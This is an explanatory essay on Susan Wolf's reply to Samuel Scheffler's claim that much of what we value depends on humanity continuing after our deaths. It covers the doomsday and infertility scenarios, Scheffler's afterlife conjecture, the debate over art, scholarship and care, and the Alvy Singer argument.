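# Susan Wolf's "The Significance of Doomsday" and Scheffler's Afterlife Thesis

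## Scheffler's thesis and the question Wolf takes up

"The Significance of Doomsday" is an essay by the American philosopher Susan Wolf about what would happen to the value of our lives if we knew that humanity was about to die out. It appeared in 2013 as a commentary on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that much of what we care about matters to us only because we expect other people to go on living after we die. Wolf agrees that this expectation is very important to us but denies that losing it would justify lasting despair. She thinks people facing extinction could still lead meaningful lives, and that after the first shock they would have no good reason not to "snap out of it", as John Cottingham quotes her in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

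### The lectures and the book

The exchange between Scheffler and Wolf began at the Tanner Lectures on Human Values, held at the University of California, Berkeley, from 13 to 15 March 2012. Scheffler, who teaches philosophy and law at New York University, gave two lectures, the second titled "How the Present Depends on the Future" (NYU Law, 2012). On the third day he held a seminar with his commentators, Wolf, Harry Frankfurt and Seana Shiffrin.

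The book based on the lectures, *Death and the Afterlife*, by Scheffler, Frankfurt and colleagues (2013), added a fourth commentary, by Niko Kolodny, and a closing reply by Scheffler. It also includes a third lecture, on the fear of death, which Scheffler says in the acknowledgments he wrote for a Chicago conference on the philosopher Bernard Williams in October 2011. The German edition, *Der Tod und das Leben danach* (2015), reprints the acknowledgments in translation. Wolf's comments at Berkeley addressed the other two lectures, which are the relevant ones here.

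### Two scenarios

Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean the continued life of *other* people after one's own death. He calls this the collective afterlife where he needs to distinguish it from the religious idea. In *The Afterlife* (2012), the published text of the Berkeley lectures, he admits that the title is "a bit of a tease", since he does not believe that anybody survives their own death. When he writes about what "we" would feel, he means people who share this disbelief, and he does not insist that all of them would feel the same.

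Scheffler's argument starts from a thought experiment, the doomsday scenario. You will live a normal lifespan, but you know that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler asks how this knowledge would affect you for the rest of your life. He concedes that the story leaves out a lot, such as whether anyone else knows, and that nobody can check a guess about how they would respond. Still, he thinks a few things are fairly clear. Hardly anyone would be indifferent because they won't be alive to see it, so we care about some things that we will never experience. Hardly anyone would weigh the end of love and friendship against the end of torture and genocide before deciding whether to be upset. Most of us would feel what he calls "profound dismay", and many of our projects, cancer research being his usual example, would come to seem less worth pursuing.

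In the doomsday scenario, an asteroid kills everyone still alive a month after your death, including people you love. They die suddenly, and many of them die young. That would be enough to horrify you even if the rest of humanity survived, so our horror at the scenario is poor evidence of whether we care about humanity as such.

Scheffler therefore brings in a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. In this infertility scenario, no more children can be born, so humanity dies out even though nobody dies early. If the prospect still appals us, grief over particular people's early deaths cannot explain why, and there are no definite future people to grieve for either. Scheffler concludes that we are reacting to the end of humanity itself.

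The second scenario doesn't remove every other reason for distress. Particular nations and traditions would still end sooner than they otherwise would, and Scheffler accepts that people attached to them would mourn them. There is also a selfish reason to dread it. The youngest generation would grow old with nobody left to grow food, run hospitals or look after them, and their bleak prospects might make life worse for everybody older. Scheffler answers by supposing that robots could keep the last people comfortable to the end. He finds it "incredible" that we would then face extinction as calmly as we now face our own deaths. A different worry is that people in the novel are suffering because they grew up believing that humanity would continue. A generation that had always known it was the last might accept the fact much as we accept our own mortality. Scheffler doubts this, and thinks it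 at least as plausible that such people would lack confidence in their activities from the start.

Both replies rest on Scheffler's sense of what people would feel, and they give a reader who doesn't share it little other reason to accept them. The reply about robots seems stronger, since it is hard to believe that a shortage of nurses explains all the horror of the infertility scenario. The reply about a generation raised without hope is closer to a guess, and it bears on whether people could adjust, a question Wolf cares about.

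### The afterlife conjecture

James imagines a world of boredom and listlessness in which even sex loses its appeal. Scheffler finds this suggestive but says that a novelist has no special authority on the matter. He needs only a more modest assumption, which he calls the afterlife conjecture: people in the infertility scenario would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them.

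The three parts of the conjecture follow from Scheffler's view of valuing. He thinks that valuing something involves emotions and reasons for action as well as a belief that the thing is good. A person who values playing the cello believes that it is worthwhile, is open to joy or frustration over how it goes, feels that these emotions are deserved, and treats facts about the cello as reasons to do things, such as practising. The conjecture predicts damage to the belief, the emotions and the reasons together.

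It also matters *how* the damage comes about. Scheffler points out that a mineral deficiency might make us lose interest in our pursuits too, but we would not conclude that we cared deeply about the mineral. The deficiency would merely cause the loss of interest, whereas the coming end of humanity would strike us as a *reason* to think that other things mattered less. This difference matters to the argument because it lets us ask whether extinction would be a good reason for people to give up on their activities, a question that doesn't arise for a mineral deficiency.

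Scheffler says he finds the conjecture plausible and hopes his audience will too, but he does not try to prove it. He proposes to "just stipulate" that it is true, so the conclusions he draws from it depend on that assumption.

### Three kinds of dependence

Assuming the conjecture is right, Scheffler distinguishes three claims about what exactly depends on the collective afterlife. Much of the disagreement with Wolf depends on the differences between these claims.

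Attitudinal dependence is the psychological claim that things matter to us only if we are confident that there will be a collective afterlife. Evaluative dependence is the claim that, whatever anyone believes, things are valuable only if there will be a collective afterlife. Justificatory dependence is the claim that we are justified in attaching importance to things only if there will be a collective afterlife. These formulas are simplified, because Scheffler's view allows exceptions. He thinks, for instance, that relief from severe pain would still matter in an infertile world.

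Scheffler gets from the first claim to the other two by imagining a drug that gives people a false belief in the collective afterlife. In his example, you live in the infertile world, your work has come to seem worthless to you, and someone offers you the drug. Scheffler expects that, before taking it, you would not think it was about to make your work valuable again. You would think that the work's value depended on whether there would really be future people, which the drug does not affect. So you seem to accept evaluative dependence.

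He then adds an all-powerful being who offers to make things matter to you again, either by restoring humanity's future and your well-founded belief in it or by giving you the drug. If only your state of mind counted, you would have no reason to prefer one to the other. Scheffler assumes we would not think them equally good. On the drug, your work would matter to you again, but you would be making a mistake in caring about it as you did. If that is your reaction, you seem to accept justificatory dependence as well.

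Of the three dependence theses, the afterlife conjecture directly supports only attitudinal dependence, as Scheffler himself writes. It indirectly supports the claim that we tacitly take value and justification to depend on humanity's future, but we might be wrong about that. Someone convinced that a curse had made their paintings worthless would have just as little use for a pill that made them forget the curse, even if the paintings were good.

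Scheffler acknowledges this gap and says that the evaluative and justificatory claims could be false. He thinks this is unlikely for work with a distant goal, such as cancer research, or for efforts to keep a particular community or tradition going, but he is less sure about scholarship. He imagines a historian in the infertile world who loses faith in a planned study of Bulgarian military history. The historian might be mistaken, and the study might be worth as much as ever. Or the historian might have discovered that the value of such work had always depended, more than we realised, on its place in a continuing human history. Scheffler is tempted by the second answer, though he also sees the appeal of the first. Roman Altshuler attributes a stronger view to him in *The Significance of Future Generations* (2020), writing that for Scheffler the projects would lose their significance "objectively".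 Scheffler probably leans that way for many projects, but his lectures are more cautious.

If the historian is making a mistake, people in the infertile world could be talked out of their despair or work their own way out of it, but encouragement would be irrelevant if the historian has discovered something true. Wolf, who already had her own theory of what makes a life worth living, takes up this dispute in her essay.

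### Wolf on meaning in life

Wolf had also given Tanner Lectures, at Princeton in November 2007. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2007), she argues that philosophers tend to sort our motives into self-interest and duty, and so overlook much of what motivates people day to day. Her examples include sitting for an hour in a drab hospital room with her irritable brother and staying up all night to sew the wings on her daughter's butterfly costume. Neither act particularly benefits her, and morality doesn't require either. She acts out of love, and she thinks people can act in much the same way for the sake of philosophy or a garden.

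In Wolf's account, a life has meaning when a person is actively and lovingly engaged in projects that are worth the engagement. She summarizes this by saying that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". A worker who does useful things but feels alienated from them lacks the attraction, and may rightly sense that something is missing. A man who lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand may be thoroughly absorbed, but Wolf would not call his life meaningful on that account, because the project lacks worth. Admiring good things isn't enough either, since the person has to *do* something about them, for example by making or protecting them.

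Wolf's main test case is Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone uphill for ever. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods took pity on him and put a substance in his veins that made him love rolling stones. Taylor thought this would turn a wretched existence into a very good one. Wolf disagrees because she thinks the labour is as futile as before, and Sisyphus now either sees something in it that isn't there or has become too dull to notice what he is missing.

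Like Scheffler's drug, this substance brings back the feeling that an activity matters without making it matter, and neither philosopher is satisfied with that. So Wolf cannot defend the people of the infertile world simply by predicting that they would cheer up. If their projects had become worthless, good spirits would leave them no better off than the contented Sisyphus. For her position to hold, a good number of projects must keep their worth without a human future, which means that evaluative dependence must be false of them.

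Her theory of meaning does not settle whether they would. Wolf tells her Princeton audience that she has no theory of objective value and no sure way to tell what has it. Some of what she says there sounds like Scheffler. She suggests that we want our lives to have a worth that others could recognise, and that a scorned artist or lonely inventor may keep going because they think people will one day understand their work. Without future generations, that day may never come. But she also allows that whoever recognises this worth may be imaginary, and holds that a project can be worth doing even when nobody knows about it. On this view, the last people on earth could still have meaningful lives.

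Wolf also distinguishes meaning from happiness. Someone with a fulfilling life "has no guarantee of being happy", she writes. Nursing a sick friend or writing a book can bring a great deal of worry and pain, and people who love what they are doing put up with it. A roller coaster or a hot fudge sundae, on the other hand, gives pleasure without adding much meaning. Wolf can therefore accept that the last generation would be sad, perhaps for most of their lives, and still hold that their lives could be meaningful.

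### Where Wolf starts

According to *Comments to Death and the Afterlife* (2014), an anonymous blogger's summary with page references, Wolf begins her essay by granting that people's trust in humanity's survival has an "enormous" influence on how they think of what they do and why it is worth doing. According to the summary, she is cautious about predicting how people would react to doomsday, and she does not separate that question from how they should react.

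Other readers have wanted a sharper distinction between how people would respond and how they ought to. Travis Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, allows that people might respond just as Scheffler predicts, but thinks that often they ought not to. Cottingham praises Wolf for concentrating on how we ought to react, which he considers the more philosophically interesting question. His reading is somewhat at odds with the blogger's account, but probably both are right about different parts of the essay, since a writer can start without separating the two questions and still finish with advice.

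There is some reason to consider what people would feel and what they should feel together at first. As Scheffler's historian illustrates, if what thoughtful people would feel is part of our evidence about what has value, then a prediction about their feelings already bears on what they should feel. The reasons people have can also affect how they feel, since people often recover from a blow when they see that they still have good reasons to carry on. If the last generation had such reasons, some of them would presumably notice, and the afterlife conjecture might then describe their first few years after the news better than the rest of their lives.

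## Which activities would keep their point

Whether the last generation would have such reasons depends on what was left for them to do. Scheffler and Wolf both think that some activities would keep their point and others would lose it. They agree about a fair number of these, including cancer research and close relationships, and disagree most clearly about art and scholarship.

### What Scheffler expects people to give up

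Scheffler picks out four kinds of activity that people facing extinction would probably see less reason to pursue: projects with distant goals, work made for an audience, activities that keep a tradition going, and efforts to help a particular group survive.

Scheffler uses cancer research as an example of a project with a distant goal. A cure may be a long way off, so if humanity ends early, probably nobody will ever find one. Even a cure found tomorrow would help people for only a short time, whereas most of a cure's value lies in sparing large numbers of people over many years. Scheffler thinks either problem is enough to put a project at risk of losing its point. Much of science and technology has at least one of these problems, as do political activism, building infrastructure and protecting the environment.

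It can seem unremarkable that researchers would give up on a cure for cancer if humanity were about to die out, since people drop goals they know they can't reach. Scheffler agrees that they do, but finds it surprising that people take up goals they won't live to see achieved. A researcher who expects a cure in a hundred years works on it despite knowing she will die first, but the death of everyone else would put her off. This is a good reply if the question is how much we care about what happens after we die. It doesn't show that extinction would spoil activities that can succeed within our own lifetimes, and cancer research is the wrong example for testing that.

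Some distant goals don't need people around to benefit from them. In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Altshuler considers the effort to save the African rhino from destruction by humans. If an asteroid is about to destroy the planet, saving the rhino seems like wasted effort. In the infertility scenario, the same work might become more urgent, because conservationists would only have to protect the rhinos until the last humans were gone.

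Scheffler is less sure about work made for an audience. In a popular piece for NYU Law, he writes that novelists, playwrights and composers "might see little point" in going on, since they often have a future audience or a legacy in mind. In the lectures, he asks whether historians, anthropologists and theoretical physicists would carry on as before, and answers, "Perhaps, but the answer is not obvious."

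Scheffler uses "tradition" to mean a practice whose purpose is to preserve what people value beyond the life of any one person or generation. A cantor who teaches an old liturgy to children, for example, is looking after something that others will look after later, and that part of the job makes no sense if nobody will take over. The same is largely true of working to keep a small nation or a scattered community in existence. Scheffler expects the damage to be worst where long-term survival is the explicit aim. A person who simply enjoys singing the liturgy is taking up something the tradition offers, and it is less clear that they would have to stop.

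### Reading, food and sex

Scheffler also suggests, more tentatively, that extinction might take the appeal out of things that seem immediately rewarding, such as reading *The Catcher in the Rye*, trying to understand quantum mechanics or eating an excellent meal. He says that we count such things as parts of a good life, and that our idea of a whole human life may tacitly include its place in a long chain of generations. If so, we can't assume that a good meal would mean the same to people who knew the chain was about to end.

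Scheffler admits that this will strike some people as implausible and that individuals would probably differ. When discussing the doomsday scenario, he had picked out comfort and pleasure as the pursuits least likely to suffer. He goes further because of P. D. James's novel, which is weak support. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, points out that society in the novel breaks down partly because people expect to have nobody to look after them in old age and start hoarding goods. In the film version, the fighting continues even after a baby is born.

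Scheffler's own distinction between causes and reasons also raises a difficulty. He speaks of a "generally depressive effect" on people's motivation, and depression can certainly put people off food and sex. But a depressed person who doesn't eat a good dinner hasn't necessarily discovered that it is worth less. The loss of appetite might be no better evidence about value than Scheffler's mineral deficiency was. To show that the dinner really was worth less, he would need the idea about the chain of generations, which he offers only as a possibility.

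### His exceptions

Besides relief from severe pain, Scheffler expects friendship and other close relationships to keep mattering, and perhaps to matter more, because people would turn to each other for comfort. But he thinks a friendship might suffer if the friends no longer cared about any of their outside interests, which usually give them things to do and talk about.

The collective afterlife would still matter. People in an infertile world would despair because they cared a great deal that humanity had no future.

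Games are a stranger case. A Monopoly player badly wants to put a hotel on a square but knows that the hotel has no importance outside the game. News of human extinction can't make this ambition pointless because, as Scheffler says, "it was already pointless". But people might still stop playing. He suspects that we enjoy games partly as a rest from things that really matter, and that rest may lose its charm when little seems to matter. Or people might play more than ever, using make-believe importance as a substitute for real importance, much as the characters in James's novel lavish attention on dolls and pets.

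### Wolf's answer

According to *Comments to Death and the Afterlife*, Wolf concedes that even committed hedonists, with Mike Tyson and Donald Trump as her examples, might easily lose interest in their pursuits. But she suggests that the reason could be the social nature of value rather than the absence of future generations. Presumably, she means that it's hard to enjoy a party when everyone else there is miserable. If so, hedonists need cheerful company more than future generations, and they could enjoy their pursuits again once other people recovered.

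Wolf then points out that people rightly reconsider their goals when the relevant facts change. So she needn't disagree with Scheffler about cancer research. A scientist who stops looking for a cure that will come too late to help anyone is sensible, and may still find plenty to do, such as treating existing patients. Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin takes Wolf to mean something like this in *How Climate Change Threatens Meaning in Life* (2021), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association). On his reading, people might get over the shock and take up different pursuits that they still found worthwhile. He applies the idea to a world too hot for anyone to go outside by day, where people who used to love the outdoors might come to value looking after one another in their grief. They would value quite different things, but they would still have things to value and their lives would still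 have meaning.

Wolf thinks it possible but unlikely that people would stop making art and doing scholarship. She says many artists and scholars hope only to make a small contribution to the current generation and give little thought to later ones. This seems true of much academic work. For example, Scheffler's historian of the Bulgarian military could probably expect a few dozen careful readers, most of them alive today.

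Wolf also holds that caring for and comforting other people would remain meaningful. This is probably her strongest example, because Scheffler's own exceptions support it. If it still matters that people are free of severe pain, then nurses and anaesthetists still have important work, and so do the people who train them, feed them and keep the hospital's electricity on. An ageing population with no young people would need more of this work every year. Scheffler could reply that people can't live on mutual care alone, for the same reason that friendships need outside interests. This worry is fair, but it would apply fully only if art, learning and pleasure had also lost their point.

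Wolf agrees with Scheffler that people in this position would not be happy, but she claims that their lives could be meaningful anyway, which her account of meaning allows. In his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Cottingham quotes her as saying that there would still be time to "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other".

The table compares the two philosophers' views. A dash marks an activity on which neither Cottingham nor the blogger reports an opinion of Wolf's.

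| Activity | Scheffler | Wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer research | Would lose most of its point | People would rightly reconsider it |
| Art and scholarship | Might lose their point, though he is unsure | Artists and scholars would probably carry on |
| Keeping a tradition going | Many such projects would seem less important | — |
| Helping a group survive | Would be bound to fail | — |
| Food, sex and other pleasures | Might lose their appeal | Even hedonists might lose interest |
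| Relief from severe pain | Would still matter | — |
| Caring for and comforting others | Close relationships would keep much of their importance | Would still be meaningful |
| Games | Might or might not keep their appeal | — |

### Would artists carry on?

Harry Frankfurt, another commentator in the book, goes further than Wolf. He thinks that whatever we value for its own sake would keep its value, including music, friendship, comfort and pleasure. In a passage Altshuler quotes, Frankfurt says that producing a marvellous painting, string quartet or novel may be "enormously satisfying to the artist" even if nobody will be around to admire it after doomsday. By the blogger's account, he says something similar about medical research, which people might happily do even if no future patient would benefit. He even sees a possible advantage in losing the future, since we could then attend to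 what is valuable in itself.

Altshuler replies that valuing a kind of thing is different from valuing the work of making more of it. He might go on believing that philosophy is worthwhile and still see no point in writing any. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island with a quill and a scroll, knowing that the sea will swallow the island soon after his death and before anyone can find it. Altshuler asks whether Frankfurt would still write his response to Scheffler, and suspects that most of us wouldn't. Some artists may have such a strong need to express themselves that they would work anyway, but he thinks they are rare, because art takes hard work and doomsday might destroy the motivation for it.

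He also argues that achievement depends partly on how others receive the work. Philosophers want their peers to approve of their papers, he says, and not only to get published. The quality of the work shows when others appreciate it. As Scheffler allows, an imaginary audience might serve this purpose, but it's harder to write for imaginary readers when you are certain there will never be real ones.

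The island example removes living readers as well as future ones, but in both of Scheffler's scenarios the artist still has contemporaries. Altshuler anticipates this objection, which fits with another of Frankfurt's suggestions, that we need other people to be aware of us, whether they live now or later. Altshuler answers that we want approval to last, since otherwise we can't tell good work from a passing fad, though he adds that faddish work would be as useful as ever for getting a job if universities kept hiring. He also argues that a creative work may get some of its value from contributing to a continuing conversation. But a novel published in the first year of the infertility scenario could have readers for another eighty years or so. Few novels last that long now, and most fads end much sooner.

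Altshuler mostly discusses what would motivate artists, while Timmerman asks whether they would be right to lose their motivation. He imagines a sculptor called Alice, whom a gallery has hired to carve an ice sculpture for a single night. It will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and the guests won't discuss it with anyone else. Halfway through the carving, Alice learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will still see the sculpture and enjoy it as much as she had expected. Timmerman believes Alice would be mistaken to think her work was now worth less because the tradition of sculpture was coming to an end, though he accepts that reasonable people can disagree.

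Alice's example works well against the idea that all art depends on a continuing tradition, but it doesn't apply to an artist who was counting on posterity, because Alice never was. Timmerman's other artist, a brilliant playwright at work on a masterpiece, can still see her play performed next spring and be proud of it, but she has lost the audiences of later centuries. If she was writing partly for them, she has reason to be disappointed. Whether she has a reason to stop depends on how much of the play's value lay in those later performances, and for most plays it can't be very much.

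Timmerman thinks this holds well beyond the arts. He says that people mostly choose their careers, hobbies and goals to affect people who already exist, and that those who don't could switch to something comparably meaningful. He has no figures for this, but it is plausible for teachers, cooks, shopkeepers and amateur musicians.

### What people say they would do

Much of this is prediction, and Hiller has urged philosophers to join social scientists in studying how people value future generations. Nobody seems to have tested the afterlife conjecture directly. The closest evidence is a few opinion polls, none of which places respondents in Scheffler's scenario.

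In a 2016 survey about the most likely causes of human extinction, the polling company YouGov also asked people in Britain how they would spend their last 24 hours on earth. Family or friends came first, with 44%, and 6% mentioned eating or drinking. In 2012 YouGov had asked about a last year on earth, in a poll for the travel company First Choice. Just over half chose time with loved ones, 22% chose seeing the world, and 7% chose quitting their jobs and relaxing. *If You Knew the World Was Ending, Which One of These Would You Do?*, from the radio station Sunny 92.3, reports another YouGov poll, which asked 5,000 Americans to imagine the world ending within ten years. More time with loved ones again came first, with 52%, while 16% would have as much fun as possible, 10% would try to save humanity and 8% would change nothing.

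These answers fit what Scheffler and Wolf both say about close relationships. They don't help settle the disputed cases, because the respondents were imagining their own early deaths. Someone with a year to live has good reason to leave a novel unfinished, whether or not humanity survives. In Scheffler's scenarios people live out their normal lives. Many would have decades left, and most would need more to do than say goodbye to their families.

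A study of a computer game provides some evidence of what people do when a world is about to end. In *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped*, Kang, Blackburn and colleagues (2017) studied 270 million records of what players did in a test version of the online role-playing game ArcheAge. The players knew that the company would delete all their data when the test ended. Towards the end, they largely stopped completing quests and building up their characters. A few became more likely to kill other players, but there was no other widespread change in behaviour. This is roughly what Wolf would expect, since people dropped the goals that needed a future and otherwise carried on. But the study is weak evidence about real extinction, because the players were losing only a game and had the rest of their lives to go back to.

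Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 66% to 70% of people in their American and Chinese surveys thought it would be bad if humanity died out within a hundred years. The loss of all human progress was among the reasons respondents endorsed most strongly. Religious belief may also affect people's reactions. In two experiments by Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant to an article predicting the end of humanity than people who didn't. This is no objection to Scheffler, who leaves such believers out of his "we", but it does suggest that reactions would vary. Neither group asked whether people would go on painting or studying history.

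For now, the predictions on both sides are informed guesses, as Scheffler and Wolf both more or less admit.

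## Would it be rational to lose heart? The Alvy Singer argument and Scheffler's reply

Wolf also has an argument that doesn't depend on guessing how people would behave. Humanity will die out eventually. Most people know this and still go to work, fall in love and write books. If they are right to carry on, it is hard to see why an earlier extinction should make so much difference to whether those things are worth doing.

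### Alvy Singer's homework

Scheffler raised the problem himself in his lectures, using a scene from Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* (1977). Nine-year-old Alvy Singer has stopped doing his homework, so his mother takes him to a doctor. Alvy explains that the universe is expanding and will some day break apart, which will be the end of everything. His mother can't see what this has to do with him, since "Brooklyn is not expanding". The doctor tells him that it won't happen for billions of years and that we have to try to enjoy ourselves in the meantime.

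In his review of the book for Boston Review, the philosopher Mark Johnston retells the scene and suggests that it would get fewer laughs if Alvy's physics book had proved that the universe would break apart in six months. But Alvy would then be about to die himself. Scheffler avoids this complication by imagining that the universe will end soon after Alvy's natural lifespan. In that case, he says, "Alvy might have a point", and it could be a serious question whether he still had reason to do his homework.

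Scheffler takes it as a fact that the distant end of humanity doesn't affect most of us in this way, apart from the odd anxious moment. He thinks we wouldn't mind if humanity lasted for ever, but for our peace of mind we only need it to survive for "a healthy and indefinitely long period" after we die. He is not sure that we have a *reason* for being content with this. He guesses that we can't really grasp billions of years, that we judge what matters in daily life on a much smaller scale, and that we are "simply confounded" when we try to fit the two together.

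This guess is awkward for Scheffler because a failure to grasp large numbers is a cause, like the mineral deficiency in his example, and not a reason. If nothing else keeps us calm, someone with a better imagination might find the end of the universe as demoralising as an asteroid strike, and they might be right to feel that way.

### From a distant end to a near one

According to *Comments to Death and the Afterlife*, Wolf finds the difference between our two attitudes troubling for Scheffler because she takes people to be rational. Cottingham reports that she draws the opposite lesson from Alvy. He has plenty of time and reason to do some useful homework, and the same would be true of people who knew that extinction was near. The following steps reconstruct her argument from these two accounts and are not in her words.

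1. Humanity will die out some day, however long it lasts.
2. This doesn't make our present activities pointless.
3. An earlier date would not by itself make an activity pointless either, unless the activity needed the time that was lost.
4. Many worthwhile activities don't need that time.
5. So people facing extinction would still have good reasons to pursue those activities, and once the shock had passed they should "snap out of it".

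The exception in the third step allows for cancer research, and the fourth step relies on Wolf's examples of art, scholarship and care. The third step is also somewhat intuitive. If Alvy learned that the universe had only half as many billions of years left as the doctor had said, he would have no more reason to skip his homework than before.

However, the argument can also be run backwards. Suppose you are certain that painting would be pointless in the infertility scenario. If you accept that the date makes no difference, you should conclude that painting is pointless already, because humanity will end anyway. That would mean Alvy was right and the doctor was wrong to reassure him. The first and third steps establish only that we should take the same attitude to the near and distant cases, not whether that attitude should be cheerful or gloomy.

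Choosing between these depends on which judgment we trust more. We have much experience of finding things worthwhile in a world that will end, but nobody has lived in the infertile world. Peter Stone, who reviewed the book for Metapsychology in 2014, sees no reason to trust anyone's intuitions about life there, including his own. If we have to give up one of the two judgments, it should probably be the one about the infertile world, and giving that up favours Wolf. Still, Scheffler can keep both if he can show that the third step is false and that the date matters in its own right.

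### Does the date matter?

Berel Dov Lerner, in a 2015 review for Philosophy in Review, asks whether we should worry that humanity will last only millions, thousands, or even hundreds of years if it is absurd to worry that it will last only billions.

Many small cuts to humanity's future can matter together even if no single cut makes the difference. Losing one minute of a fortnight's holiday doesn't spoil it, but losing almost all of it does. So Scheffler can reasonably hold that humanity needs a long future without saying how many years would be enough. But he does need to explain what the extra years would do for us, just as anyone could explain what a fortnight's holiday is for.

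Scheffler emphasizes that knowing we will die doesn't undermine our projects, whereas learning that humanity was about to end would. Altshuler objects that this compares an eventual event with an imminent one. To match the doomsday scenario, we should imagine somebody who learns that they will die soon, and such news does upset people's projects. We choose projects with a rough sense of how much time we have, based partly on our life expectancy. A student with six months to live may sensibly abandon a six-year degree, even though she always knew that she would die eventually.

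If a change of date can rationally matter this much to one person, it could rationally matter to humanity too. But the student gives up her degree because there isn't time to finish it, so her case also fits the exception in Wolf's third step. She doesn't have to conclude that her friendships or her favourite novels have lost their value. The comparison therefore shows that the date matters for projects that need time, which Wolf accepts, but not whether it matters for anything else. People in the infertility scenario are also much better off than the student, because they lose none of their own years.

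Altshuler describes an even closer parallel, in which people who have always been immortal suddenly become mortal. Some of them were trying to sail around the universe or record the death of every star. Becoming mortal would wreck these plans, but it doesn't follow that mortal lives are pointless. We cope with mortality because we grew up with it and chose projects that suit it. Scheffler concedes something similar when he says that people who discovered in middle age that they were mortal would surely take it badly.

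This gives some support to the idea that people could adapt to being the last generation. If our projects suit our lifespans, people who had always known they were the last could choose projects that suited a short human future. Scheffler thinks they would lack confidence from the start, and Altshuler doesn't draw the hopeful conclusion, since he accepts the afterlife conjecture. But that conclusion is a natural extension of his point about mortality, and Wolf could use it.

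A desire to leave something behind might explain why it matters when humanity ends, even for finished work. Trisel (2004) sets out the argument that people want to leave a lasting trace of their existence, and that a physical trace isn't enough. They want other people to appreciate their artwork, for example, and would not be satisfied if it sat on a desolate planet for countless years. Appreciation requires future generations, so it matters how long humanity lasts.

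How much this proves depends on how long the trace has to last. If people want admirers for all eternity, they will be disappointed anyway, and Alvy has a point. If a few centuries would be enough, a near end deprives them of something that a distant end doesn't. That would be a real reason to treat the two cases differently, of the kind Scheffler couldn't supply. But, as with Timmerman's playwright, it is more a reason for disappointment than for giving up.

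### Johnston's Ponzi scheme

Johnston worries instead that Scheffler's view might prove Alvy right. He distinguishes two claims. The weaker is that things can matter now only if humanity has a future. The stronger is that they can matter now only if that future includes people who lead what Scheffler calls value-laden lives, full of activities and relationships they value.

Johnston isn't sure whether Scheffler accepts the stronger claim, but he finds it hard to accept the weaker claim alone. Johnston would find it at least as demoralising as extinction if our descendants were going to be Mafia-like families fighting across the galaxy, or to do nothing except appear in reality shows. If we need the future to make our own small efforts worthwhile, the mere survival of human bodies doesn't seem to be enough.

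Nobody comes after the last generation, so on the stronger claim their lives can't be value-laden. Their parents' only successors are people whose lives aren't value-laden, so the parents' lives can't be value-laden either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier generation, including ours, and we could escape it only if humanity went on for ever. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money and collapses when no new ones join. A mother he met at a dinner party claimed that nobody can flourish without children who flourish. Her view has the same problem, since the last people will have no children.

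The weaker claim avoids the collapse because Y's lives meet its condition as long as Z will exist, and only Z's lives fail to meet it. Oddly, Z's lives are then empty, yet they are all that keeps Y's lives from being empty too. Requiring a longer future doesn't help if that future has to be valuable. Suppose a life is value-laden only if five hundred years of value-laden lives come after it. No one in the last five hundred years of history meets this condition, so the people just before them are followed only by lives without value, and their own lives lack value too. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier generation, as before.

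Johnston's reasoning yields a short argument against the stronger claim. If humanity will end and at least some people have had worthwhile lives, then someone's life will be the last worthwhile one. No worthwhile lives come after it, so its worth doesn't depend on later ones. Anyone who accepts the stronger claim must therefore deny that any human life has ever been worthwhile, or hope that humanity never ends.

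Johnston's own solution is that much of what we value doesn't depend on the future. His examples are the joy of eating, conversation, making love, raising children and listening to music, along with helping people in distress and being thankful for what humanity has already had. He thinks that thankfulness might sustain people in the last days, as it sometimes sustains the dying, though he expects horror to mute it. Scheffler could answer that this assumes what he had questioned, since he doubts that even a good meal would be as rewarding without a human future.

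Still, Scheffler never claimed that everything depends on the future, and partial dependence has different results. Suppose each generation gets 60 points of value from things that are good regardless of what comes later, plus 40% of the next generation's total. Z then has 60 points, Y has 84, X has about 94, and generations long before the end have almost exactly 100. The numbers are invented, and neither Scheffler nor Wolf proposes such a model. But it shows that someone could consistently think a near end would take away much of the value in our lives and a distant end almost none. Every generation's total falls to zero only if we replace the 60 with zero, which would mean that all value depends on the future.

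If value works at all like this, Wolf is wrong to suspect that Scheffler's two attitudes are inconsistent. But even Z keeps 60 points, so her advice to the last generation could still be good. She and Scheffler would then disagree about how large the independent share is, and no argument about Alvy can settle that.

### What Scheffler says in reply

Scheffler answers his commentators in the book's final chapter, "Death, Value, and the Afterlife: Responses". On its first page he calls the lectures "exploratory and speculative" (quoted in Stone). More importantly, he concedes, "I do not claim to have a solution to the Alvy Singer problem" (quoted in Lerner), so he doesn't present his remarks about our trouble with large time spans as a full answer.

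Another of his concessions bears on Johnston's two claims. Lerner reports that, when pressed, Scheffler allows that matters might be different if we expected our successors to be "thoroughly and irredeemably depraved". So the mere survival of humanity may not be enough. This moves him closer to the stronger claim, but he needn't accept it. He could require that future people be reasonably decent without requiring that their lives be value-laden in the full sense. The last generation could meet that condition, so the loss of value in their lives would not spread to earlier generations.

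Wolf and Frankfurt had also objected to Scheffler's claim that our reactions to extinction reveal the limits of our egoism. If the end of humanity would ruin my own ability to value things, I have a selfish reason to want humanity to continue. Johnston reports Scheffler's answer that the word "egoism" isn't very important. Whatever we call our concern, the survival of strangers would still matter to us in a way we hadn't noticed.

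The reviewers don't report Scheffler's reply to Wolf on art, scholarship and care, so the lectures are the best guide to his view of them. There he pairs the historian of the Bulgarian military with a political philosopher who no longer sees the value of writing more articles on liberty and equality, or on how to interpret John Rawls's difference principle (roughly, that inequalities should benefit the worst off). He admits that either might be making a mistake. Timmerman adds, without saying where, that Scheffler has doubted that people would take up other projects as meaningful as those they had lost.

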